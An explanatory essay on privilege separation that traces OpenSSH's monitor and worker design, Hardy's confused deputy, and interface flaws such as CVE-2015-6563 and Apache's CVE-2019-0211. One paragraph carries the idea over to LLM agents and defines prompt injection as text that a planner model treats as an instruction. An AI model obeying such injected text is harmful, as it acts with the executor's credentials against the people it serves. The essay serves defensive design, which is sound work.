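# Privilege separation and the requests a trusted component accepts, from OpenSSH to LLM agents

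## Why splitting a program leaves its trusted half exposed to requests

Privilege separation splits a program in two so that a mistake in one part does not give an attacker the powers of the whole. One part deals with the outside world and has no special rights. The other, trusted part has those rights, does not handle outside input, and acts on requests from the first. OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to distant computers, is the standard example, and some mail servers and web browsers use the same design. Because the two parts still have to communicate, an attacker who takes over the exposed part can send requests to the trusted one. The protection therefore depends mostly on which requests the trusted part will carry out.

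### Processes, privileges and the superuser

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. The operating system normally prevents one process from reading or changing another's memory. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, the network and the rest of the hardware. To open a file or start another program, a process makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel grants or refuses the request according to the user the process belongs to. A privilege is a security attribute that a process needs to perform a certain operation.

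Unix systems traditionally have only two levels of privilege. According to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*, a process running as user number 0, called the superuser or root, bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks, while every other process is subject to all of them. A program that needs one of root's powers therefore gets all of them. Linux has since divided root's power into smaller units, but the manual describes one of these as broad enough to be called "the new root".

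Processes can still exchange data through inter-process communication (IPC). A socket or a pipe carries messages from one process to another. Shared memory is a region that two processes can both use, and if both can write to it, one may change its contents after the other has read them.

A remote-login server may run wholly as root because it needs root's powers to accept connections on its reserved port, read the secret key that proves the machine's identity, check passwords, and start a session under the user's name. But the same process also decodes whatever bytes a stranger sends, often before anyone has logged in. One exploitable error anywhere in that code can give the stranger control of the whole machine. Careful programming reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, discuss such an error in zlib, a compression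 library that OpenSSH's developers used but had not written, so no audit of OpenSSH's own source code could have found it.

### The monitor, the worker and the request interface

Provos and colleagues divided the login server into a *monitor* process, which keeps root's privileges, and a *worker* process, which handles the network traffic without them. (Their paper calls the worker the "slave"; "worker" is the term in MIT's lecture notes, *Privilege separation in OpenSSH*.) When the worker needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor checks that the request is valid and currently permitted, performs the operation and sends back the result. An attacker who exploits an error in the decompression code now gains control of a process that can do little by itself.

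The *request interface* consists of all the messages, arguments and shared data through which the worker can influence the monitor. The idea predates the name and appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which describes a "protected subsystem", a collection of procedures and data that other programs can enter only at designated points.

The design of this interface determines what an attacker gains by taking over the worker. The login server must sign a message with its private key to prove its identity, and the worker runs that part of the protocol. Provos and colleagues recommend that the worker request a signature from the monitor rather than the key itself. If the monitor gave the worker the key, an attacker in control of the worker could copy it and impersonate the server from anywhere, long after losing access to the machine.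 With signature requests, the attacker can still do harm by obtaining signatures while in control of the worker, but the key stays in the monitor.

Splitting an existing program can also expose functions that had no reason to distrust their arguments. Before the split, calls to these functions came from inside the same program, but afterwards they may come from an attacker. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, argue that almost all modern tools for dividing programs concentrate on keeping the parts' memory separate and neglect this change in who may be calling.

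The design is also less common than its reputation suggests. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) searched 1,520 applications in the Debian software archive, each with more than 1,000 installations, and found fewer than 56 that use it. They predict that interface flaws will become the main vulnerabilities if the practice spreads. In support, they cite such flaws in OpenSSH, Firefox, Nginx and Chrome, whose developers had taken care over the split.

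### What the attacker controls

A threat model describes what the attacker can do and which defences still hold. In the usual model for privilege separation, the attacker already controls the worker completely, by whatever means. This *compromised worker* can send any request, with any arguments, in any order. The isolation between the processes still holds, so the attacker cannot access the monitor's private memory or break the kernel, and can reach the monitor only through requests and shared data.

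A compromised worker can attack a monitor by changing the order of its requests. Suppose a monitor has one operation that sets up a data structure and another that uses it. The worker's original code always calls them in that order, and the monitor's programmer may never have considered another. A compromised worker can call the second operation first and make the monitor use uninitialized memory. Lefeuvre and colleagues treat such unenforced assumptions about order as a separate class of flaw.

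The assumption that isolation holds favors the defender. Provos and colleagues explicitly make this assumption for the system-call interface, and they exclude denial of service (exhausting the machine's memory or processor time). The 2024 survey objects that real kernels, compilers and processors all have flaws that can defeat separation, and cites Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit how processors execute instructions ahead of time. The objection is sound, but a monitor that carries out the wrong request fails even when the isolation between the two processes is perfect.

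### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) is the best-known account of a program carrying out the wrong request, and it involves no break-in. Hardy called it a nearly true story. It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler there, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, was named (SYSX)FORT, meaning the file FORT in the directory SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

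Hardy's group then altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a fixed file, (SYSX)STAT. Ordinary users had no right to write in SYSX, so the group gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own home directory. The same directory held the company's billing records, which the compiler had no need to touch, in a file named (SYSX)BILL.

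A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler held the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected each. The compiler could refuse to write in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. A rule against the name (SYSX)BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files, and programmers would have to change the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Hardy's group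 granted the license, which made it wrong even though nobody had changed it.

He attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user and its license. It should have used the user's authority for debugging output and the license for statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. The term *confused deputy* comes from this case and describes a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a party that lacks it.

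Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, puts the definition formally. Write Priv(p) for the privileges of a party p, each privilege being a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource. A confused deputy occurs when a user U and a deputy D meet four conditions:

1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U).
2. (o, r) is in Priv(D).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

In Hardy's story, o is "write" and r is (SYSX)BILL. Gallo's Priv(U) includes operations that U is entitled to *cause*, as well as those U can perform directly. If it included only the latter, every monitor would meet the definition, since a monitor's purpose is to do what the worker cannot. The login worker is entitled to cause a signature but not the release of the key. Somebody has to decide where that entitlement ends, and the monitor has to enforce the decision, or nobody can say whether a given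 request was an abuse.

Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, which are unforgeable references that each identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. (Linux uses the same word for its units of root power, which are largely different.) With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user who has no right to write to the billing file has no such capability to give. Hardy had a stake in this conclusion because his company, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on accepting his remedy.

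### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two principles from the *Basic Principles of Information Protection* section of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper are directly relevant here. *Least privilege* means every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. *Complete mediation* means the system must check that every access to every object is authorized.

The home files license broke the rule of least privilege, because the compiler needed to write to one file but could write to a whole directory. A license for (SYSX)STAT alone would have reduced the damage but not prevented it. A user could still have named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output and destroyed the statistics, and Hardy warns that this file needs protection too.

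At Tymshare, the operating system did check the request to open the billing file, but it checked the compiler's authority instead of the user's. Saltzer and Schroeder had already written that complete mediation implies a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request, and this request reached the operating system as the compiler's own. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the weakness by this loss of origin. Its definition is narrower than Hardy's because it covers only requests forwarded to an outside party.

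### Over-broad requests, confused deputies and forgeable state

An *over-broad request* is one that accepts arguments the worker doesn't need for its legitimate job. For example, a worker may need to read only one settings file, while the monitor will return the contents of any file the worker names. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the problem because the worker's code only names the settings file, but a compromised worker can name the password file. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths, so they wanted protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line.

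In a confused deputy problem, the argument may be one that would be reasonable coming from someone else. For example, a monitor might delete temporary files for many users, each with a separate worker. If it checks only that a file is temporary and that the monitor itself has permission to delete it, one user's worker can have another user's files deleted. The monitor also needs to check whether the user behind the request is allowed to delete that file.

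*Forgeable state* is information that the monitor relies on but the worker can write or replace. Suppose the same monitor does look up which user each worker serves, but in a list stored in memory that the workers can alter. The check runs as designed, but it compares the request with an entry the attacker wrote. Lefeuvre and colleagues also describe cases in which a program checks a value in shared memory and an attacker changes it after the check but before the program uses it. One defence is to copy the value into private memory, then check and use the copy.

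These categories overlap. Lefeuvre and colleagues define every interface vulnerability as an instance of the confused deputy problem, and the cause is often an over-broad request or a forged record. Hardy's compiler accepted a file name without restricting where it pointed, and it also mixed up two authorities. The separate names are still useful because the repairs differ. Narrowing the arguments a monitor accepts can stop a request from reading arbitrary files, but the monitor's list must also be kept in safe memory to prevent forgery.

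Software agents built on large language models (LLMs) divide their work along a similar line. The *planner* is the language model that proposes the next action, and the *executor* is the ordinary program that holds the credentials and carries the action out. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) uses both terms in this sense. A *tool call* is the structured request the planner sends to the executor, made up of a tool name and argument values. *Prompt injection* is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model treats as an instruction. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) writes in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that the attacker in a prompt injection controls content and not code.

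## OpenSSH: a short list of permitted requests, and a username sent twice

An operating system can confine a program from outside by limiting which files it may open and which system calls it may make. This works poorly for a login server, because only the server records whether a remote user has given the right password. Without that record, the operating system has to allow everything that any logged-in user might properly do, and an attacker who takes over the server can do all of it. Provos and colleagues built the restriction into the server instead. Their monitor tracks how far each login has progressed and accepts only the requests that belong to that stage.

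Every connection has its own monitor and its own worker. The monitor creates the worker as a copy of itself, and the worker then gives up root privileges. It restricts its view of the file system to an empty directory, so it has no files to open, and switches to a user ID that nothing else on the machine uses. It communicates with the monitor through a pair of connected sockets. Privilege separation had been on by default for 14 years by December 2016, according to the OpenSSH *release 7.4* notes, and has since become mandatory, according to *README.privsep*.

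### Information, open files and a change of identity

Most of the worker's requests are *informational*, meaning that the worker asks for information and the monitor replies. The request message starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit number for the type of request. The monitor may keep a copy of the request and its reply, and some kinds of login depend on this. In a challenge-response login, for instance, the user must correctly answer a new challenge each time. The monitor creates the challenge, keeps it, and later checks the response against its own copy. The worker could generate a random challenge just as easily, but MIT's lecture notes explain that the monitor's verdict depends on the challenge being fresh. If the worker supplied the challenge, a compromised worker could reuse an old one with its old answer.

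A *capability* request gets the worker an open file that it could not have opened itself. A Unix process refers to an open file by a file descriptor, a small number that has meaning only inside that process, but the kernel can copy a descriptor from one process to another. Passing descriptors this way is about as close as ordinary Unix comes to Hardy's capabilities. For example, a remote session needs a pseudo-terminal, a software stand-in for a keyboard and screen, and setting one up requires root privileges. The monitor sets it up and passes the descriptor to the worker, which can then use that terminal but still cannot open others.

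Some old systems cannot pass descriptors, and Provos and colleagues accepted that privilege separation on those systems would have to end once the user had logged in. A few such systems remain, including QNX 6 and SCO OpenServer 5. According to the release notes for OpenSSH 10.6 (OpenSSH, 2026), the process that served a logged-in user on them still ran as root, so it could make connections and open network ports that the user's own rights would not have allowed. The developers have switched off the two features involved and intend to drop support for these systems unless somebody finds an alternative.

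*Change of identity* was the hardest request to implement. After a login the worker should run with the user's rights, but Unix has no portable way for a process without root's powers to switch from one user to another. The worker therefore packs up the session's encryption keys, its packet counters, any network data still waiting and the state of the compression, and then exits. The monitor starts a new worker, which switches to the user's account and unpacks this state. The new worker does the unpacking because the old one may have corrupted the data, and a process with only the user's rights can do less harm with it than the monitor could. Provos and colleagues also considered keeping the first worker alive and starting a second one for the user's shell. That would have avoided the transfer, but it would have required a third process for every login, more copying of data and more coordination.

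### The table of permitted requests

The monitor is a finite-state machine, meaning a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and accepts only certain inputs in each. A table in its source code lists the requests, the function that handles each one, and flags that restrict its use. These are the main entries for the stage before login in the 2003 paper:

| Request | What the monitor does | Restriction |
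|---|---|---|
| MODULI | Returns numbers for the key exchange | Once |
| SIGN | Signs a hash of the key exchange | Once |
| PWNAM | Looks up a username and stores it | Once |
| AUTHSERV | Records which service the client wants | Once |
| AUTHPASSWORD | Checks a password | Authentication |
| KEYALLOWED | Checks whether a public key is acceptable for this user | Authentication, but cannot complete a login |
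| KEYVERIFY | Checks a signature made with that key | Authentication |

The "once" flag makes the monitor disable a request after serving it. The authentication requests all become available when the monitor has a username. A correct password or a valid signature completes the login, but an acceptable public key does not, because anyone could present one. The code therefore has a separate flag for requests that may decide a login, and KEYALLOWED, the public key check, lacks it.

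When the monitor starts, it accepts only MODULI and SIGN. After the key exchange it accepts only the username lookup, and after the lookup it accepts the authentication requests. Once the user has logged in, the monitor uses a different table of permitted requests. If a forbidden request arrives, the monitor terminates. The worker's own code should never send one, so its arrival is good evidence of a serious error or an attack. Because the monitor serves a single connection, terminating it doesn't end anyone else's session.

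### One password login, message by message

1. A client connects. The main server process starts a monitor, the monitor starts a worker, and the worker takes over the network traffic.
2. The two sides begin to agree on an encryption key. The client asks for numbers of a certain size to calculate with, and the worker forwards that size. The monitor picks suitable numbers from a file that the worker cannot open and sends them back.
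3. The server has to prove its identity. The worker computes a hash, or short digest, of the values the two sides have exchanged and sends it to the monitor, which signs it with the server's private key. The worker passes the signature to the client. Both sides encrypt everything from here on.
4. The client sends a username, and the worker forwards it. The monitor looks up the name, stores it and replies whether this user may log in. If the answer is no, the protocol carries on as usual but every attempt to log in fails.
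5. The client sends a password, and the worker forwards that too. The monitor checks it against the account whose name it has stored and answers yes or no.
6. After a yes, the worker hands over its state and exits, and the monitor starts a new worker under the user's account.
7. The new worker asks for a pseudo-terminal and receives its descriptor, and the user's shell starts.

The password request contains no username. The monitor uses the one from the earlier lookup, and it accepts only one lookup per connection, so a compromised worker cannot have the password checked for one account and then log in to another. The worker also cannot change the result of the check. If it reports to the client that a wrong password was accepted, the monitor still has no record of a successful login and will not start a process under the user's account.

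### What a compromised worker can still do

Unlike a stolen private key, a signature is useful for only one connection, because the hash in step 3 covers random values chosen for that connection. A compromised worker can still abuse the signing request by submitting the hash from someone else's connection, since a hash does not show which connection it came from. MIT's notes call this "slightly worrisome". The attacker could impersonate the server in that one connection, but could not collect signatures for future connections, whose random values do not exist yet. The "once" flag limits each connection to one signature before login.

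OpenSSH still adds limits of this kind. A client can ask the server to prove that it holds its host keys by signing with each one. OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) limited the server to at most one signature per key when answering such a request.

The key could also reach the worker without any request, because the worker starts as a copy of a privileged process. Release 7.4 fixed a theoretical leak of this kind, reported by Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero. When the server read its keys, it used realloc, a standard function that enlarges a block of memory and may move the contents elsewhere, so fragments of a key could in principle have remained in memory that the worker inherited. The developers had not seen this happen with keys of normal size.

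A compromised worker can also try passwords, though anyone who can reach the server over the network can do much the same. It can ask about one username and have a password checked, but it cannot list the users or read the password file. After a login it can do whatever that user can do. It can also open network connections, so it might send spam or reach other machines that accept anything from the server's address. The 2003 design did not prevent this, and Provos and colleagues suggested a separate system-call filter to do so. Other workers were better protected. Even if they shared a user ID with the compromised worker before login, it could not debug them, because the operating system allows only root to debug a process that has dropped from root to another user.

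### What the line counts measure

Provos and colleagues counted 17,589 lines of code (about 68 per cent) that ran without privileges after the split and 8,391 (about 32 per cent) that ran with them, including code from outside libraries. The monitor itself was 900 lines. They changed about 950 of the existing program's 44,000 lines and wrote about 3,000 new ones for the monitor and for packing up data. Many of the changes only wrapped a function call so that it went to the monitor. On their test laptop, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with the split and 0.767 without it, a difference within measurement error.

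"Preventing Privilege Escalation" estimates from line counts that two thirds of newly discovered programming errors would give an attacker no extra privileges. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it rests on the doubtful assumption that errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. The worker has to decode anything a stranger sends, while the monitor reads a few messages of fixed structure, so MIT's notes compare what an attacker can send to each part as well as the number of lines. On that comparison, the monitor looks safer than its share of the code suggests. Line counts also don't measure how much damage a single error can do, and one bad line in 900 can be enough to give an attacker root access.

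Past flaws are better evidence. Provos and colleagues examined five earlier errors in OpenSSH or its libraries that could have given an attacker root, three of them before any login, and found that privilege separation would have contained all five. None of these errors could have been in the request interface, because it was new. They warned that an attacker might send the monitor badly formed requests to trigger a programming error, so they wanted the interface carefully audited, kept the number of requests small and had the monitor check each one strictly. The two flaws discovered in 2015 could be exploited with well-formed requests.

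### The password of one account and the login of another

Both flaws were in OpenSSH's support for PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), a library that lets an administrator choose how programs on a machine check who a user is. One module might use the local password file and another a company directory. In June 2002, interactive login through PAM did not yet work with privilege separation, according to OpenSSH's *README.privsep* (2002).

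On 10 May 2003 Damien Miller, an OpenSSH developer, replaced the existing PAM code with FreeBSD's version. In *New PAM code landing (at last)*, Miller (2003) told users that the change was large and would probably break things. He had tested it only with basic password modules, and nobody had answered his calls for more testing, although the code had been in use on FreeBSD for some time. He refused to enable the new code's support for threads because he did not want their complexity in the monitor. The change, *Merge FreeBSD PAM code* (djm, 2003), added four requests to the monitor's table.

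One of the four, named PAM_INIT_CTX, prepared the monitor for a conversation with PAM. It carried the username, which the worker had already sent in the lookup. The sequence went like this:

1. In the username lookup, the monitor stored two things: the name, and the account record that goes with it, which includes the user number.
2. In PAM_INIT_CTX, the worker sent a username again. The monitor replaced the stored name with this one and left the account record as it was.
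3. PAM checked the password for the stored name.
4. After a success, the monitor logged in the user identified by the account record.

An honest worker always sends the same name twice, but a compromised one could send root's name in the lookup and an ordinary user's name in the second request. If the attacker had that user's password, PAM would correctly accept it, and the monitor would then open a session for root. Moritz Jodeit of Blue Frost Security found the flaw, and the company's *BFS-SA-2015-002* (2015) describes it. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2015-6563. The catalogue's description, reproduced in Ubuntu's *CVE-2015-6563* (2015), attributes the flaw to the monitor's acceptance of "extraneous username data".

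If a PAM session was already open when PAM_INIT_CTX arrived, the 2003 version of the imported code compared usernames to check whether the session belonged to the same user. If the names differed, it closed that session and opened one for the new name, treating a change of user in the middle of a login as normal.

The username was forgeable state, in the terms of the previous section. The monitor kept it in private memory that the worker could not touch directly, but the worker could overwrite it by sending a permitted request. Process isolation therefore did not protect the username. The "once" flag on the lookup did not protect it either, because the second name arrived through a different request.

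According to OpenSSH's *release 7.0*, an attacker needed valid credentials on the machine and the ability to run code in the process that handles connections before login, which takes a separate flaw. The server also had to be running the portable version of OpenSSH, made for systems other than OpenBSD, with PAM enabled. These conditions make the flaw much less dangerous than one that a stranger can exploit without a second flaw. But the monitor exists to protect the machine when an attacker can run code in that process, and in that situation the flaw made credentials for any account as useful to the attacker as root's.

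Jodeit (2015), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, traced the vulnerable code to the merge of 2003. It had been in OpenSSH for 12 years, with privilege separation on by default throughout. Blue Frost Security reported the vulnerability on 10 August 2015, and the developers released version 7.0 with the fix the next day. *Don't resend username to PAM; it already has it* (Miller, 2015) deleted three lines, one of them blank, and added none. The worker no longer sends the second username, and the monitor no longer reads one. The monitor could instead have compared the two names and stopped if they differed, but that would have left the redundant argument in the interface and added a check that a later change might break.

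In a 2015 blog post, *OpenSSH, PAM and user names*, the FreeBSD developer Dag-Erling Smørgrav disputed that this was a bug. He argued that PAM's specification requires programs to let the username change during a login. For example, a site may want many people with separate passwords to share one "template" account, or may need to translate Windows usernames into Unix ones. Smørgrav did not object to the patch, and he agreed that the monitor has to treat the worker as possibly hostile. In his examples, a PAM module installed by the administrator changes the name, whereas the flaw in OpenSSH let the worker change it.

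Smørgrav also objected that NIST, the US standards agency that scores published flaws, had rated this one as too easy to exploit. NIST reasoned that someone who already controlled the worker's user number could attach a debugger to the worker and change the username, without needing a flaw in the worker's code. Smørgrav replied that such an attacker would only be turning one set of elevated privileges into another. NIST's scenario is also less plausible on systems where only root may debug a process that has dropped its privileges.

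OpenSSH's *release 10.3* (2026) fixed another username mismatch, introduced in version 10.2p1. PAM and the rest of the server could end up working with different users if a PAM module changed the username between login attempts. The error involved no compromised worker. As in 2015, it arose because two parts of the program kept separate records of who was logging in.

### Valid requests in the wrong order

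Jodeit's other finding, CVE-2015-6564, depended on the order of requests rather than on a false argument. PAM_FREE_CTX, another of the requests from 2003, ends the conversation with PAM and frees the memory that the monitor used for it, but the monitor kept its pointer to that memory. If a compromised worker sent PAM_FREE_CTX and then another PAM request, the monitor would use the freed memory, which might by then hold something else. This is called a *use-after-free*, and attackers can often exploit one by arranging what the memory holds next.

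PAM_FREE_CTX carried the "once" flag, so the worker could not have the same memory released twice. The flag limited how often the worker could make a request, but not which requests could follow it. The 2003 state machine did not close this gap, because it enforced order only between broad stages. Once the monitor had a username, it accepted the authentication requests in any order.

Blue Frost Security examined what an attacker might gain from the flaw. The released memory had held the numbers of the two sockets through which the monitor communicated with PAM. If an attacker could replace them, the monitor might send its queries to the compromised worker instead of to PAM, and the worker could then approve any login. But only a request with the flag for deciding logins may complete one, and PAM_FREE_CTX was the only PAM request with that flag. That request could be made only once, and the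 attacker would already have used it to release the memory. Blue Frost Security concluded that this most probably blocked the attack. It found no other worthwhile use for the flaw, but allowed that someone more inventive might.

That check worked partly by luck, since it was meant to catch a handler that wrongly reported success. It worked here because it restated a rule about the outcome (these requests may never log anyone in) that applied whatever path the monitor had taken. Miller (2015), in *branch master updated (88763a6 -> 5e75f51)*, fixed the fault itself with a small change that set the pointer to null after releasing the memory. A later request that tries to use the null pointer will normally crash the monitor, which ends the attacker's own connection.

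On the mailing list, the security developer Solar Designer asked whether administrators who had turned off the interactive login method were safe. Jodeit answered that the setting, which applied only to clients, did not change which requests the monitor accepted. As long as PAM was enabled, a compromised worker could send every PAM request and could at least trigger the use-after-free.

The question then went unanswered for a year. In September 2016, Miller (2016) replied in *Re* that a reminder had prompted him to make three changes to the monitor so that it enforces the expected flow of requests more strictly. A fourth change, for the GSSAPI login method, still needed testing. GSSAPI had its own sequencing fault as late as October 2026, when release 10.6 fixed two related problems. The server could confuse the state of one login attempt with that of the next, and credentials from a failed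 attempt could remain available after a later attempt succeeded. The server now clears the state before each attempt and stores credentials only after a success.

### The shared memory that compression needed

The change-of-identity request also relied on shared memory, the one part of the interface that was not a message. SSH can compress its traffic with zlib, which builds a dictionary from all the data it has processed so far, so the new worker had to take over the old worker's dictionary unchanged. zlib kept this dictionary in blocks of memory linked by pointers, which Provos and colleagues could not pack into a message without rewriting the library. Instead, they gave zlib a special memory allocator that placed the blocks in a region shared by worker and monitor, where they stayed at the same addresses after the worker exited.

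MIT's notes point out in the design's favour that the monitor passed this memory to the next worker without looking at it. That is true of the compression data, but the monitor also had to take over the allocator's records of which blocks were in use. According to the 2003 paper, those records were in a second shared region. An attacker who controlled the worker could write to both regions.

In 2016 the allocator was found to have a fault. Arch Linux's *CVE-2016-10012 log* describes a bounds check, a test that a request for memory stays within limits, which some compilers removed when they optimized the program. Compilers may do this when a test relies on behaviour that the C language leaves undefined, because they are allowed to assume that such behaviour never occurs. Someone auditing the source code would therefore have seen a check that was missing from the running program. The allocator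 was reachable even when the administrator had disabled pre-login compression. A compromised worker might have used the fault to attack the monitor, though Arch Linux rated its severity as low.

The developers removed the shared memory that year. They could do this because they had stopped supporting compression before login, which had become undesirable for cryptographic reasons anyway. The allocator had no purpose without a compression dictionary to carry over. Provos and colleagues had noted in 2003 that systems without shared memory could disable compression and keep the rest of the design. Web servers continued to use similar shared records, with more serious results.

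### Separate programs for separate stages

Until 2024 the listener, the monitor and the worker were all the same program, sshd, running in different roles. Release 9.8 began to divide it, keeping the listener in sshd and moving the code for individual connections to a program named sshd-session. A diagram in *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?*, a mailing-list discussion, shows a listener that runs as root and accepts connections, a monitor for each session that also runs as root, and an unprivileged process that handles key exchange and authentication with the client.

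OpenSSH 10.0, released in April 2025, also moved the code for the login stage into a third program, sshd-auth. The developers said this gives the code most exposed before login an entirely separate address space from the code for the rest of the connection. Unlike separate programs, a process that starts as a copy of another inherits its memory layout, so an attacker who learns where things are in one learns a good deal about the other. The change also saves a little memory, because the server can unload the login code after login.

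None of this protects against the monitor's own errors. In July 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed regreSSHion, a timing error in privileged code that ran when a client took too long to log in. An attacker could exploit it without compromising a worker or forging a request. The monitor can also handle a valid request incorrectly. OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) say that version 10.6p2, released on 5 November 2026, works around a way to bypass password checks on some Linux systems without PAM. The developers place the root cause outside sshd.

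Dividing the server into more programs also means that more data crosses between them, and each program has to check what it receives. OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) added stricter validation of the connection state passed between the separated processes, to harden the server against attacks on sshd-auth and sshd-session. It also changed how the server handles configuration settings so that they pass between the processes more exactly. A month later, release 10.5 changed public-key login so that the server checks whether the administrator allows a key's type before decoding the key, instead of afterward, which lets a stranger reach less of the decoding code.

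## Apache, PHP-FPM and Nginx: records the unprivileged workers could rewrite

OpenSSH removed its shared memory in 2016, but web servers kept theirs. Apache and Nginx serve web pages, and PHP-FPM runs PHP scripts for a web server. All three have a parent process, which usually runs as root, and workers that handle visitors' requests under an account with few rights. The parent, which has the monitor's role, starts workers, replaces any that crash and stops surplus ones.

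To manage its workers, the parent has to know what they are doing. By default, PHP-FPM starts with two workers and can run at most five, according to a disclosure on the security site Openwall (2021). It adds workers when all the existing ones are busy and stops some when traffic is light. Apache and PHP-FPM therefore keep a status table, the *scoreboard*, with a record for each worker. The record contains the worker's process ID (the number the kernel uses to identify it), whether it is busy, and details of the request it is handling.

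### How a status table becomes a request interface

Workers could report each change in a message, but their status changes with every visitor, and each message would require system calls to send and receive. Shared memory has less overhead, because the parent can directly read the values that workers write. The kernel does not examine individual writes, because it has already given the workers permission to write to the whole table. An Apache worker is supposed to maintain only its own record, but it can read and write all of them (cfreal, *CARPE (DIEM)*, 2019).

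A worker can write to the table without sending the parent a message, so a programmer listing the requests a worker can make might well leave the table out. But if the parent uses a value from the table to decide what to do with root's rights, a worker that can write that value can influence the decision, as it could with an argument in a request.

Apache's early scoreboard flaws are simple examples. The parent read process IDs from the table and sent those processes SIGUSR1. This is a signal, a brief notice from one process to another, and it ends any process that has not arranged to handle it. Ordinary processes may signal only those of their own user, but root may signal any. A worker could therefore write another program's process ID in the table, and the parent would send that program the signal. The parent was then a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The US National Vulnerability Database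 (NVD) entry *CVE-2002-0839 Detail* describes the flaw in Apache 1.3 before version 1.3.27. Five years later, Cox (2007), in *CVE-2007-3304 httpd scoreboard lack of PID protection*, recorded much the same flaw in versions 1.3.37 and 2.2.4, and noted that local users could exploit it only where they had permission to run scripts on the server.

A local user could also change the field that recorded the same table's type, making the parent release memory incorrectly and crash as it shut down, according to *CVE-2012-0031* (2012) in GCVE, another public vulnerability database. Apache rated the severity as low.

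OpenSSH's monitor can refuse a message that arrives at the wrong stage of a login. Apache's parent process couldn't make this kind of check, because it received no message when a worker wrote to the table. A false value stayed there until one of the parent's routines read it, perhaps hours later, when the worker might no longer exist.

### Apache: a bucket number used without a bounds check

The most serious of Apache's scoreboard flaws, CVE-2019-0211, affected versions 2.4.17 (October 2015) through 2.4.38. These versions could divide Apache's workers into groups called buckets. Each bucket had its own sockets for incoming connections and its own lock, which stopped two workers from trying to accept a connection at once. The parent kept the list of buckets in private memory, but it recorded each worker's bucket number in the scoreboard so that after a restart it could put the replacement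 in the same bucket.

Apache used these numbers in a *graceful restart*, which replaces the old workers with new ones while the parent keeps running. Standard Linux configurations do this once a day, when they start new log files. For each worker that had exited, the sequence was:

1. The parent read the old worker's bucket number from the scoreboard.
2. It made a copy of itself to serve as the new worker. The copy still had root's rights.
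3. The copy looked up that number in the list of buckets, without checking that the list was long enough.
4. It followed the bucket's lock record to the address of a function, and called that function.
5. It gave up root's rights and started work.

If the number is valid, step 3 finds a real bucket. But a program finds an entry in a list by calculating its distance from the start, so a number outside the list leads to some unrelated part of memory. That part could be the shared region, whose contents a compromised worker controls. The new process would then call a function of the attacker's choosing as root. If it had given up root's rights before using the number, the attacker would have gained only an ordinary worker's rights.

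Charles Fol, who writes as cfreal, reported the flaw on 22 February 2019. Apache's security team sent him a patch to review on 7 March and released version 2.4.39 on 1 April. *CVE-2019-0211* (Ruggeri, 2019) announced the flaw, rated it "important" and said that non-Unix systems were not affected. It also said that the hostile code in a worker could be a script.

Many Apache servers run PHP inside the worker process, and a hosting company may let hundreds of customers upload their own scripts. An attacker on such a server may therefore be a customer whose code the worker already runs, whereas an attacker in OpenSSH has to break into the worker before attacking the monitor. A PHP script still has no normal way to write to the scoreboard, so the attacker needs a bug in the PHP interpreter that gives access to the worker's memory.

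Apache's developers could have repaired the flaw with a bounds check. They instead stopped reading the number from shared memory, and the parent now calculates it:

bucket = slot mod number of buckets

The slot is the position of a worker's record in the scoreboard, and "mod" gives the remainder after division. With four buckets, the worker in slot 10 belongs to bucket 2. The result is always a valid bucket, whatever the workers have written. According to its log message, Apache also made the change to simplify the code and to help with a fault in which the routine that adjusts the number of workers could start or stop workers in buckets it wasn't responsible for. The old field is still there, but a comment in CentOS's *httpd 2.4.37 CVE 2019 0211.patch* marks it as deprecated and always zero.

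Attackers have exploited this flaw, but public records contain little about how. According to GCVE's *CVE-2019-0211* (2019), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 3 November 2021 and set a deadline of 3 May 2022 for installing the update. The listing date does not show when attacks began. The entry names no attacker or victim and lists use in ransomware campaigns as "unknown". It is good evidence that somebody exploited the flaw successfully, but not that such attacks were common.

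### PHP-FPM: addresses that the root process followed

PHP-FPM's scoreboard had a more obvious weakness. Besides the workers' records, the shared memory held a list of pointers to those records and a count of the records. The root process relied on both. When a worker exited, the root process followed the pointer to that worker's record and cleared the record. When it started a new worker, it went through the pointers to find an unused record and marked it as taken.

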